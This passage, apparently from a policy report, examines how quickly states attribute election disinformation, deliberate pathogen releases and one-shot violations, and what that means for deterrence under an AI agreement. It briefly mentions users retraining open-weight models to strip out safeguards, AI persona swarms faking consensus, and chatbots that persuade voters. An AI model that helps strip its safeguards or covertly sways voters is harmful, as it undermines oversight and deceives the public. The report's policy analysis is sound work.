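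In 2024, American agencies were much faster. On 24 October, a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots cast for Trump. County officials called it a fake the same day because the envelopes were wrong. The next day, 11 days before the vote, the FBI and two other agencies blamed Russian operators. They were about as quick to attribute a video in which a supposed Haitian immigrant claimed to have voted several times in Georgia.

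Researchers had already followed the group behind the ballot video, which they call Storm-1516, for about a year. That probably explains some of the speed of the attribution. The agencies also published only a few sentences of conclusion and almost no evidence.

### Romania's intelligence files

Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. Ten days later the president released intelligence files about the campaign. According to the files, some 25,000 TikTok accounts had become active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user had paid influencers about $381,000 to promote Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. The files pointed to a state actor and to methods Russia had used elsewhere, but contained no direct proof that Russia had directed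 the operation. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

Part of the evidence soon looked weaker. The files had likened one influencer campaign to a Russian operation in Ukraine, but later that month the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for the campaign. The party denied that it had meant to help Georgescu. In September 2025 prosecutors gave a fuller account of Russian-linked online activity and charged Georgescu over an alleged plot to seize power after the annulment. He denies the allegation. The stronger public case for Russian involvement came about ten months after the vote and four months after Romania had elected someone else.

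### Elections with AI-generated material

Two days before Germany's February 2025 election, the interior ministry warned that fake videos about mishandled ballots, which had appeared only days earlier, were linked to Storm-1516. Germany did not formally accuse Russia until December, almost ten months later, when it summoned the Russian ambassador over both the videos and an intrusion into German air traffic control.

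Storm-1516 was active again before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. On 20 October an obscure account on X posted two videos, probably made with AI, that accused a Democratic Senate candidate of misconduct. Fifteen automated accounts shared them at once, and three large accounts did so about 12 hours later, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. By late the next day, X had suspended two of the accounts, including a large one, and the other two large accounts had deleted their posts. Several research groups attributed the videos to Storm-1516 that week, more than ten days before the vote but after most of the early audience had seen them.

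In 2026 the public learned the US government's view less directly than in 2024. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) relays a September New York Times report on intelligence assessments of Russian AI disinformation. In October two Democratic lawmakers described a classified assessment to reporters (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). State officials and companies complained that they were getting less federal help against foreign influence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*). The agencies had shown two years earlier that they could accuse Russia within a day, so the change had more to do with politics than with their forensic ability.

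Taiwan had months of warning before its local elections of 28 November 2026. On 12 August, President Lai Ching-te accused China of spreading fake news and fake polls about the mayoral race in Kaohsiung, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Eight days before the vote, Reuters reported that Taiwan had flagged nearly 2,700 accounts to Meta, which owns the social network Threads. Taiwan also reported some 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, most of them aimed at Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). The videos had drawn 2.35 million comments, shares and other interactions.

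The accounts were weaker evidence than their number suggests. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026) quotes an internal report which concluded that operators "in China or Russia" had created them in bulk. Of 2,400 accounts, 74% listed China as their location, which is odd for accounts meant to pass as Taiwanese. Meta removed them but said that none had posted about the election and most had no followers.

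A joint investigation by BBC Verify and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter found more than 500 deepfakes attacking the DPP since May 2025, with tens of millions of views. One put the face of Puma Shen, the party's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026) summarises the evidence for a Chinese link, which included accounts connected to a Chinese company called Borderless, posts in Simplified Chinese, and posting times that matched office hours. The investigation came out about three days before the vote and about 18 months after the first videos.

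Operators who use AI sometimes leave evidence of it. In an article on a Chinese content farm, researchers found an instruction to a language model to rewrite the text for Taiwanese readers in Traditional Chinese. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but it remained in the post's editing history (Jao, 2026, *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*). The instruction is good evidence that AI was involved and who the audience was, but much weaker evidence of who gave the orders.

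Domestic rumours make it harder to trace election disinformation to a foreign state. By 16 November Taiwan's police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation, and 145 of these, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, had gone to judicial authorities. Chew (2026), in *Tackling doubt and distrust*, reports that a senior police official told journalists it was hard to determine whether the disinformation came from China because the culprits hid their locations. A ban between states would not cover a deepfake made by a Taiwanese citizen, so the accuser would have to rule out a domestic source before blaming another state.

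| Election | Material | First public attribution | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 8 November 2016 | Stolen documents, from June | Company in June, US government on 7 October | Government 32 days before the vote |
| US, 5 November 2024 | Ballot video, 24 October | US agencies, 25 October | 11 days before |
| Romania, 24 November 2024 | TikTok campaign, mid-November | Files pointing to a state actor, 4 December | 10 days after the first round |
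| Germany, 23 February 2025 | Ballot videos, February | Interior ministry, 21 February | 2 days before |
| US, 3 November 2026 | Videos about a Senate candidate, 20 October | Researchers, by 23 October | At least 11 days before |
| Taiwan, 28 November 2026 | Deepfakes, from May 2025 | Journalists, by 25 November | About 3 days before |

Attribution before a vote is possible, at least when researchers already know the group behind the campaign, but the table includes only campaigns that somebody traced.

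### Do these campaigns change votes?

In the best measurement of Russia's 2016 influence campaign, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russia's fake Twitter accounts and changes in people's opinions or votes. They surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users before the election and matched the users' answers to the posts that had appeared in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and these were mostly committed Republicans.

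That study covered fake accounts on one platform and left out the stolen emails, which reached voters through ordinary news. In *Cyberwar* (2018), the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson argued that the leaks changed press coverage enough that they probably helped Trump win. About 78,000 votes in three states decided the election, so even a small effect could have mattered. Nobody can rerun the campaign without the leaks, so whether they changed the result will probably remain uncertain.

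Ordinary campaigning also persuades few people. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, mailings and other contact in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice was zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and they soon forget what a leaflet told them.

Conversations with AI do better, at least in experiments:

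- Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before the 2024 US election, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the shifts among opposing voters were around 10 points.
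- Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Roughly 40% of the effect of a conversation remained a month later.
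- Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with about 10,400 people and found chatbots roughly as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Counting the cost of reaching people, they estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional methods, but conventional methods were much easier to use on a large scale.

These models are more than a year old, so current ones may persuade better. But the participants had agreed to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot about politics, and most voters would not do that with a stranger on Threads. A four-point shift on a scale of feeling is also a much smaller effect than 4% of voters changing sides.

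Suppose a covert campaign got 10% of voters into such conversations and 4% of those switched their vote, which are generous assumptions for the attacker. Then 0.4% of all voters would switch and the margin would move by 0.8 points. That would have been just enough to reverse the result in each of the three states that decided the 2016 election. It would not have changed the result in Taipei, where Shen lost by about 8 points with almost 90% of polling stations counted (Wu, 2026, *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*). To cause Shen's defeat, a Chinese campaign would have had to switch about one voter in 25.

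A week after Taiwan's local elections, the research group Doublethink Lab reported that posts from just 100 suspected China-linked accounts had attracted more than 25 million views (CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026)). Platforms can count views, but views are weak evidence of persuasion. The DPP won 10 of the 22 cities and counties, its best local result in a decade (CNA's *Taiwan local elections* (2026)). This doesn't prove the campaign failed, since the party might have done even better without it.

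Operators may have goals other than winning votes for a candidate. A Taiwanese official told Reuters that the accounts try to make people "grow disgusted with democracy" and stay at home. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, worry that thousands of coordinated AI personas could fake a public consensus. The chatbot experiments tested neither effect.

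On present evidence, any one campaign is likely to do little harm, with a small chance of deciding a close election. Most of a change in opinion fades within weeks. But opinion on election day decides who governs for several years, and the winner stays in office even if voters later change their minds.

### What an annulment can repair

After the vote, a court can still annul the result and order a new election, as Romania's did. Unlike sanctions, annulment takes away what the attacker gained, so an attacker that expects it has less reason to manipulate the election.

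The reversal was only partial. More than nine million people had voted in the first round, and voting abroad in the runoff had already begun when the court stopped it. The rerun took place almost six months later, in May 2025, and the outgoing president resigned before then under threat of impeachment. Election authorities barred Georgescu from standing. George Simion, a nationalist who had supported Georgescu, won 41% in the new first round, nearly twice Georgescu's share, and then lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan. The rerun took place without the suspicious TikTok campaign, but it could not restore the contest voters would have had in November 2024, and many of Georgescu's supporters believed the state had stolen the election from them.

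In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, accepted that courts may annul an election over online manipulation, but only in exceptional circumstances and where the violations may have affected the result. It added that a court should not rely on classified intelligence alone, because outsiders could not check it. A court that took this standard seriously would rarely be able to annul an election, because the effect of a campaign is so hard to measure.

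Annulment also gives hostile states a new way to disrupt elections. A state that mainly wants chaos could run an influence campaign for a candidate it doesn't care about and leave enough traces for investigators to find, so that a court annuls the result. This tactic becomes more attractive as courts become more willing to annul elections.

### Why officials hesitate to speak

An early accusation may be wrong. On 19 October 2020, two weeks before the US election, 51 former intelligence officials signed a letter about emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. They wrote that the story had the classic marks of a Russian information operation, but admitted that they had no evidence of Russian involvement. The laptop was genuine, and no evidence of a Russian role has emerged. Although the signatories had left government, the episode gave people a reason to distrust the next warning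 from serving officials.

Attribution before the vote may also look partisan, whether or not it is correct. Lai made the August accusation at a meeting of the party that the fake news was hurting. In the United States, the two lawmakers who described the Russian campaign belonged to the party it was attacking, and they feared that President Trump might use an isolated or invented piece of intelligence to reject the result. They asked the heads of two intelligence agencies to be reachable on election day so that they could contradict a false claim quickly. The party in power has an interest in controlling attribution if it can help to overturn an election.

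An accusation also spreads the material. A video with a few hundred views may get millions after a government denounces it. Meta's accounts with no followers probably reached their largest audience through news reports about them.

One response is to set the conditions for a public warning before anyone knows which side it would help. Since 2019 Canada has had a published protocol under which five senior civil servants, rather than ministers, decide during a campaign whether an incident threatens a free and fair election and, if so, inform the public. The panel made no such announcement in the 2019, 2021 or 2025 elections, so a threshold high enough to keep officials out of politics may also keep them silent. In 2025 Canada added regular briefings on smaller cases. Three weeks before the vote, officials used one to describe posts about Mark Carney, the prime minister, on the Chinese app WeChat.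 They linked the posts to the Chinese Communist Party but said they didn't think the activity had affected the election. Regular briefings seem a better model because they attract less suspicion than a dramatic announcement.

Since 2023, candidates in Taiwan have been able to ask the police to examine a suspected deepfake, and if the police confirm it, platforms must remove it within two days. Lin (2026) found in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* that nobody had reported an election deepfake through this process in three years. Lin blames the free speech safeguards legislators built into it. Two days is also slow when a video can reach 857,000 views in a day.

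Another option is for independent university panels to check official claims and publish their own, as *Contested public attributions* proposes. Researchers at Clemson University and elsewhere already do this within days, and they have less of a stake in who wins than a president does. But they recognise Storm-1516 largely by its habits, such as hiring actors, altering their faces and using the same influencers, and another group could copy these.

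Officials can also warn voters that material is fake before establishing who made it, which is necessary only for a penalty. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake news report showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Connolly said it was false, platforms took it down, and she won easily. Nobody had to find out who had made it. The Bucks County officials likewise exposed the ballot video without knowing that it was Russian. An agreement could let election authorities declare material fake within hours and leave investigators to identify the responsible state after the vote, when a mistake can no longer change the result. This would still fail against a convincing fake released on the last evening, which only the platform carrying it or the provider whose model is making it could stop in time.

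## Can attribution deter the deliberate release of a pathogen?

Doctors can treat an outbreak without knowing who caused it, just as election officials can expose a fake video without knowing who made it. But many people may have died, and the infection may have crossed several borders, before anyone suspects a deliberate release. The United States has still relied on the threat of later punishment. Bidwell and Bhatt, in *Use of Attribution and Forensic Science in Addressing Biological Weapon Threats*, describe deterrence through attribution as the government's main policy tool against biological weapons.

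### Why outbreaks are slow to trace

Unlike a wiped server, an outbreak usually isn't suspicious from the start, because people fall ill all the time. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis, Jordan et al., 2020) mentions a 1984 attack in Oregon in which the Rajneeshee cult gave 751 people food poisoning. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned that the poisoning was deliberate about a year later, after the cult's leader publicly accused former associates.

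A contagious disease also keeps spreading while investigators work. If infections double every week, ten cases become more than 10,000 in ten weeks. Governments took a median of seven months to name the culprit in the cyber operations compared earlier, and a disease could reach most of the world in that time.

To trace an outbreak to its source, investigators need early samples, a clear picture of how the disease emerged and spread, and reference material for comparison, according to *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026). Police want to preserve the samples as evidence, but health officials want to share them widely so that others can develop tests and treatments. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed after more than six years, partly because outsiders could not get early data and samples from China.

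Tracing can be quick in favourable conditions. When foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms in southern England in August 2007, the virus was a laboratory strain. Within about five weeks, investigators had linked it to a leaking pipe at a research site in Pirbright, a few miles away, but they couldn't be sure which of the organisations sharing the site had let the virus out.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

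A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone began posting letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations, and later to two senators. The illnesses ended within about two months because anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, but the investigation lasted more than eight years.

| Date | Event | Time since the first letters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October to 20 November 2001 | 22 people develop anthrax and five of them die | 2 weeks to 2 months |
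| August 2002 | The attorney general calls Steven Hatfill a "person of interest" | 11 months |
| June 2008 | The government agrees to pay Hatfill about $5.8 million | 6 years 9 months |
| August 2008 | Officials name Bruce Ivins as the culprit | Almost 7 years |
| February 2010 | The Justice Department closes the case | 8 years 5 months |
| February 2011 | A National Academies panel publishes its review of the science | 9 years 5 months |

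The letters contained Islamist slogans, and some people at first suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. The FBI then spent years investigating Hatfill, a former researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes how investigators ruled out Hatfill. They concluded that Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the same laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had helped the FBI early in the case.

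The anthrax investigation took this long despite extensive effort. The task force spent more than 600,000 working hours on it (KUNC, *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case*, 2011) and conducted 9,100 interviews on six continents (Harvard National Security Journal, *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation*, 2010). The science was still immature, and satisfactory sequencing of the anthrax genome would have cost $500,000 at the time (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, 2020).

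The genetic evidence linked the spores in the letters to a flask that Ivins kept. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the case. The FBI asked the National Research Council to review its scientific work, and the review panel found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from (Virtual Biosecurity Center, *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011)). The panel considered the link to the flask weaker than the Justice Department had suggested. This did not clear Ivins, since the case also relied on ordinary police evidence, such as unexplained hours alone in the laboratory at night.

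In the power-grid example, a penalty that came after almost seven years would count for about 24% as much as an immediate one, reducing the expected punishment from 18 to 4.4. Raising the penalty from 30 to 69 would make up for the delay, and a state that attacked another with a disease could well face a penalty that severe. Doubt about the culprit is harder to make up for. The US government wrongly pursued Hatfill and settled with him for $5.8 million. If it had accused Iraq as confidently, that amount could not have settled the mistake.

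### Thirteen years to an admission

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed scores of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Less than a year later, in early 1980, the United States said the victims had been exposed to anthrax by accident, and it correctly suspected a military laboratory in the city. Some American allies and independent experts criticised the accusation as based on thin evidence, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

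Independent proof came after the Soviet Union collapsed and foreign scientists could visit. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat explanation plausible, led a team that mapped where the victims had been. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military facility. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

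The official attribution took less than a year, the admission 13 years and the published proof 15. During that time the Soviet Union continued a large secret weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The case shows that a correct accusation may change little if the accused state can keep investigators out and other governments aren't convinced, but because it was an accident, it can't show whether attribution deters attacks.

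### Inferring the laboratory from the DNA

Since 2001, sequencing has become cheap, and researchers have looked for a more direct way to identify the maker of an engineered organism. Genetic engineers can achieve the same result in many ways, and laboratories choose differently depending on their training, habits and equipment. Each choice may be common, but the combination can be distinctive. *Genetic engineering attribution* uses these patterns to infer which laboratory a DNA sequence came from.

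Most studies use plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA that are standard laboratory tools. Researchers deposit them in a public repository called Addgene, which records who deposited each one. A program learns from some of the plasmids and then guesses who deposited the others, and its guesses can be checked against the records.

*Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA* (Nielsen and Voigt, 2018) showed that a neural network could predict which lab had engineered a piece of DNA. Alley and colleagues improved on the result with a different kind of network and simple facts about each plasmid, such as the temperature at which its host grows. *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that compares sequences directly and shows which stretches of DNA led to its answer.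 *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) describes a public competition on the problem, which 299 teams entered in 2020.

| Study | Data from Addgene | First guess correct | Correct laboratory in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 42,364 sequences, 2,230 laboratories | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 81,834 plasmids, 1,314 categories | 70% | 85% |
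| Wang and colleagues | Plasmids | 76% | 85% |
| Crook and colleagues, best team | 81,833 plasmids, 1,314 categories | 82% | 95% |

These results are impressive given how many laboratories there were to choose from. But the machine learning added less than it might seem, because a standard tool for finding similar sequences was already correct about 65% of the time on the data that Alley and colleagues used.

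The method can also clear suspects. Crook and colleagues measured how long a list of laboratories had to be to include the right one 99% of the time. Combining the four prizewinning programs reduced the list to 177 of the 1,314 categories, so investigators could set aside about 87% of them with little risk. In a real case, that could spare innocent people years of suspicion.

For an agreement between states, identifying the country a pathogen came from matters more than identifying the laboratory. Alley and colleagues found that a simple model could tell American plasmids from foreign ones 84% of the time. It picked the right country out of 33 for 76% of the foreign ones. But more than half of the plasmids were American, and the model did worse on countries that had contributed few examples.

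### From plasmids to a real attack

A program can name only the laboratories in its data. *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (Crook, Franz and Maiwald, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) points out that laboratories handling the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from public repositories. A secret weapons laboratory would be missing too. If there is a 50% chance that the culprit's laboratory is in the data, a program that is right 82% of the time about laboratories in its data would name the culprit only 41% of the time. That is far below the 75% certainty that the victim in an earlier example needed before retaliating.

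Attribution programs can at least indicate when a design's origin is uncertain. Alley and colleagues tested their model on a design they had made by combining parts from two laboratories. The model assigned a probability of about 35% to a category for unknown engineers, 3% to one of the two laboratories and 0.3% to the other, so this result would not have led investigators to confidently accuse anyone.

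A government deciding whether to punish needs to know how far it can trust a program's stated confidence in an attribution. For three of the four prizewinning teams in the competition, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 23.5 percentage points. Alley and colleagues reduced the gap in their own model to 1.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. A slightly less accurate program with reliable confidence estimates would be more useful to a government than a more accurate but overconfident one.

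Engineered pathogens are harder to attribute than plasmids because few examples are public. The Bulletin article estimates that a good system even for viral vectors, which laboratories use to deliver genes, would need ten to a hundred times more data. It proposes collecting sequences from high-security laboratories, but the collection would itself be dangerous and governments might have to keep it secret. Investigators might trace secret laboratories by looking for methods common in their country or region. Some ways of altering a pathogen leave no detectable trace, and a natural pathogen has no engineering to analyse.

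*PlasmidGPT*, a model trained on 153,208 plasmids, has the best published results on identifying the laboratory a plasmid came from. In July 2026 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the winners of a contest in which teams had 24 hours to search 600 to 800 terabytes of data for signs that someone had released or manipulated a pathogen. An official said the best methods were "orders of magnitude" better than current tools, but DARPA's *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026) gives no accuracy figures. The contest used only computer data, so it did not test whether investigators could get samples in time.

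The United States is also losing some of the capacity these tools would need. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found no national system for quickly combining genetic, medical and intelligence data. They write that access to foreign samples and information has been degrading rapidly since the US withdrew from the World Health Organization.

### Would better tracing deter anyone?

Lewis and colleagues argue that attribution would deter deliberate release. Someone may choose a biological weapon because they think they can use it secretly, and better attribution makes them less likely to stay hidden. It might also make laboratories more careful, because they could expect to be held responsible for an accident. Investment in attribution is unlikely to frighten other states, unlike some biodefence research, which can look like preparation for an attack. The methods also improve as biotechnology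 spreads, because there are more sequences to learn from.

Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that tracing won't deter attackers who want to claim responsibility or who expect to escape the consequences through propaganda. They also note that the person who designed an organism may not be the one who released it. Nearly all tests so far have used scientists who published under their own names, while an attacker could try to imitate someone else's style. Even then, they think the attacker would have to do extra work and would still run some risk of discovery.

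This last argument is persuasive for a government that expects to survive the attack and has a lot to lose. To be deterred, such a government only needs to believe that investigators might succeed. A contagious disease could also spread to its own population, which gives it another reason to hold back. The argument is weaker for a lone insider who is confident of escaping notice, and it fails for actors who don't care about punishment.

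Attackers could also imitate another laboratory's work, and the model by Baliga and colleagues suggests they would mostly frame states with an aggressive reputation. A false genetic match to a hostile state's laboratory could be very dangerous during an epidemic. That is a reason to publish the methods and their error rates before a crisis, and to treat a match as a lead rather than proof.

Many specialists no longer think one threat can deter every kind of biological attack. The summary of an April 2026 workshop by CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calls for strategies tailored to particular actors and types of attack. It reports a widespread expectation that attackers would act covertly, which makes attribution more important and more difficult. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed dissuading states by combining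 attribution, the only part that better forensics would provide, with greater transparency and clearer consequences.

### What the pathogen reveals about AI

If an attacker asked a chatbot for advice while planning a release, the pathogen's DNA would not show it. The DNA can reveal the use of AI only if a model designed part of the sequence, and usually only if the developer had the model mark its designs.

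Researchers are testing such marks, called *watermarks*, which slightly bias a model's choices so that a detector can later recognise the pattern. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) tested a watermark on two models that generate DNA. It reports that the detector found all 3,088 marked sequences from each model, even after a single-letter change, and raised false alarms on at most 0.85% of ordinary sequences. That rate is low for a test on one suspicious sequence, but a search through 10,000 ordinary ones could still produce 85 false alarms. The experiment did not show that the secret key behind the watermark is safe from attackers. *GenoTrace* (2026) reports that a watermark can survive when someone trains a new model on a marked model's output, which could help to trace copies.

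Watermarking needs the developer's cooperation, and people who run an open-weight model themselves can generate sequences without a watermark. A watermark also identifies only the model, which thousands of scientists may use.

A provider's records could fill part of this gap. When people use a biological design tool over the internet, its host can see what they ask for and may notice a suspicious pattern of requests. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that hosts of restricted tools keep logs and have a procedure for reporting suspicious activity. After an attack, investigators could give the host a sequence and ask whether any account had produced something similar, or request the records of an existing suspect.

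An AI provider's records can help investigators only if they still exist when investigators ask for them. If a case took as long as the anthrax letters investigation, a provider that deleted its logs after a year would have nothing to contribute. Investigators would also have to know which provider to ask, and with an open-weight model there may be no provider.

Companies that make DNA to order may have more useful records, because their records link a physical product to a customer, whatever software the customer used. Provatas and colleagues mention a proposal to store synthetic gene sequences and production data in repositories that investigators could search only in an emergency. These repositories would help only if the attacker had bought DNA from a participating company.

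Other states could punish an attacker without proving that an AI model was used, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons whatever tools went into them. They would need that proof mainly to hold the model's provider responsible or to learn which safeguard had failed.

### Who may investigate

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no counterpart to the OPCW. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. Years of negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

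In December 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification as one of its topics. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system. Neither initiative had produced an inspectorate by August 2026, when Sherwood-Randall and colleagues still called the UN Secretary-General's mechanism the main international instrument for investigating alleged use of biological weapons.

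Under that mechanism, which dates from the 1980s, the Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack. UN inspectors used it in Syria in 2013, when they confirmed that someone had used sarin but had no mandate to say who. Nobody has used it to investigate a biological attack. It has no standing technical capacity for such a case and depends on experts and laboratories that governments offer. Lewis and colleagues describe an effort to build a network of trusted laboratories for it. The laboratories varied in their ability to detect genetic modification.

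The mechanism is also designed for events that already look like attacks. A covert release would look like an outbreak of unknown origin, so it might not lead anyone to request an investigation. The World Health Organization has an advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, but it can only recommend studies and cannot make a government hand over samples.

If governments set up a team only after an outbreak, as they did after the attacks in Syria, the early samples may be gone before the team starts work. An AI agreement that covered biological attacks would need the permanent investigators suggested earlier. It would also need laboratories whose results the members had already agreed to accept, and a right to start investigating before anyone had shown that an outbreak was deliberate.

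### Stopping an attack before the release

Much of the harm may come before an investigation starts, so it is better to stop an attacker earlier. When someone orders DNA, for example, the company can check who the customer is and whether the sequence could be dangerous, which is known as *synthesis screening*. In the United States these checks are mostly voluntary and have significant gaps. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to make them mandatory and extend them to machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

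AI developers can also test models for dangerous capabilities before release, refuse certain requests, and verify the identity of people who want to use the most sensitive tools. These measures work less well for open-weight models, since users can retrain them to remove safeguards.

Such precautions burden many people who mean no harm. A vaccine researcher may have to wait for a DNA order or explain a project to a stranger. Some proposals limit this burden by restricting only a small, risky part of biological data and tools and leaving the rest open. The burden still seems modest compared with monitoring all AI use for signs of a cyberattack, because far fewer people order DNA or design pathogens than use a chatbot.

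Suppose that 16 people would attempt an attack if nothing stopped them. If model safeguards stopped half of them and synthesis screening stopped half of the rest, four would get through. If the fear of being traced also deterred half of the original 16, only two would get through. In practice, these obstacles together would probably stop fewer people, because someone skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the others.

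Screening and safeguards work even on people who expect never to be caught. They also produce evidence, since a company that checks its customers has a record of them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investing in attribution, model safeguards and synthesis screening together.

Early detection can limit the damage from a release. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a national system to test wastewater and hospital samples for unusual pathogens, so that health officials can respond sooner and an attacker can expect to achieve less. This is deterrence by denial, and it doesn't depend on finding the culprit. The system would also give investigators the early samples they need. If a government could pay for only one improvement, early detection would therefore be a better choice than a more accurate program for predicting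 which laboratory the pathogen came from.

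## What if a single violation is enough?

Detecting an outbreak early is so valuable because punishing the culprit later cannot undo the deaths. Other violations do their harm gradually. A state that steals designs from foreign companies has to keep stealing to keep up with them, so other governments can respond before it has made most of its gains. The threat of punishment works best against violations like this and worst against a *one-shot violation*, a single breach whose gain or harm is so large that the violator never needs to repeat it.

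### Violations that have to continue

Economists model lasting relationships as *repeated games*, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each member of an AI agreement decides every quarter whether to comply. A member that complies gets a payoff of c per quarter. A violator gets a higher payoff, t, until the others identify it after L quarters. They then punish it forever, which reduces its payoff to p. As before, each member multiplies a payoff by d for every quarter it has to wait.

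If an income is steady and never ends, the first L quarters make up a share 1 − d^L of its present value, and everything afterwards makes up the remaining d^L. Complying is therefore at least as good as violating if

c ≥ (1 − d^L) × t + d^L × p

which simplifies to

d^L ≥ (t − c) / (t − p)

The numerator is the violator's gain per quarter while it goes unpunished, and the denominator is its loss per quarter once punishment starts.

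With c = 3, t = 4 and p = 1, the fraction is one third. For a government with d = 0.9, d^L is 0.349 after ten quarters and 0.314 after eleven, so the others have at most ten quarters, or two and a half years, to respond. A more patient government, with d = 0.95 (the value used earlier for the grid attack), would still comply if they took 21 quarters. Under the ten-quarter limit, the seven months that governments typically took to attribute cyber operations would be fast enough, but the five years typical of the OPCW's reports on Syria would be too slow.

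Punishment rarely lasts forever, and punishment that starts late has to last longer to offset the violator's extra gains. This table uses the same payoffs and d = 0.9, but the violator's payoff returns to 3 when the punishment ends.

| Delay before punishment | Shortest punishment that deters |
|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1 quarter |
| 3 quarters | 2 quarters |
| 6 quarters | 6 quarters |
| 8 quarters | 11 quarters |
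| 10 quarters | 26 quarters |
| 11 quarters | None is long enough |

Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that responding faster to cheating has the same effect as dealing with a more patient government. Even fairly impatient states can sustain cooperation if they interact often and notice cheating quickly.

### When the violator needs no second chance

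Suppose A's agents shut down a rival's power grids and military networks in one night, and A's army occupies a disputed province before engineers can restore the systems. A would have no reason to repeat the attack because it would already hold the province.

The gain may put A beyond punishment. If the province is so valuable that A gets 3 per quarter even under sanctions, as much as it got by complying, the fraction in the condition rises to 1, and only immediate punishment would deter A. If A gets more than 3, no investigation is fast enough. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Sanctions have made the country poorer, but the weapons protect its government from the kind of attack that could take them away.

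The attack may also leave the victim too weak to respond. Suppose the attack is worth 100 to A, instead of the 10 in the earlier grid example, and has an 80% chance of leaving the victim and its allies unable to punish anyone. The chance of punishment falls from 60% to 12%. If punishment comes a year later, the penalty would have to be more than 1,000 to deter A, compared with about 205 if the victim could respond as usual. The penalty in the earlier example was 30.

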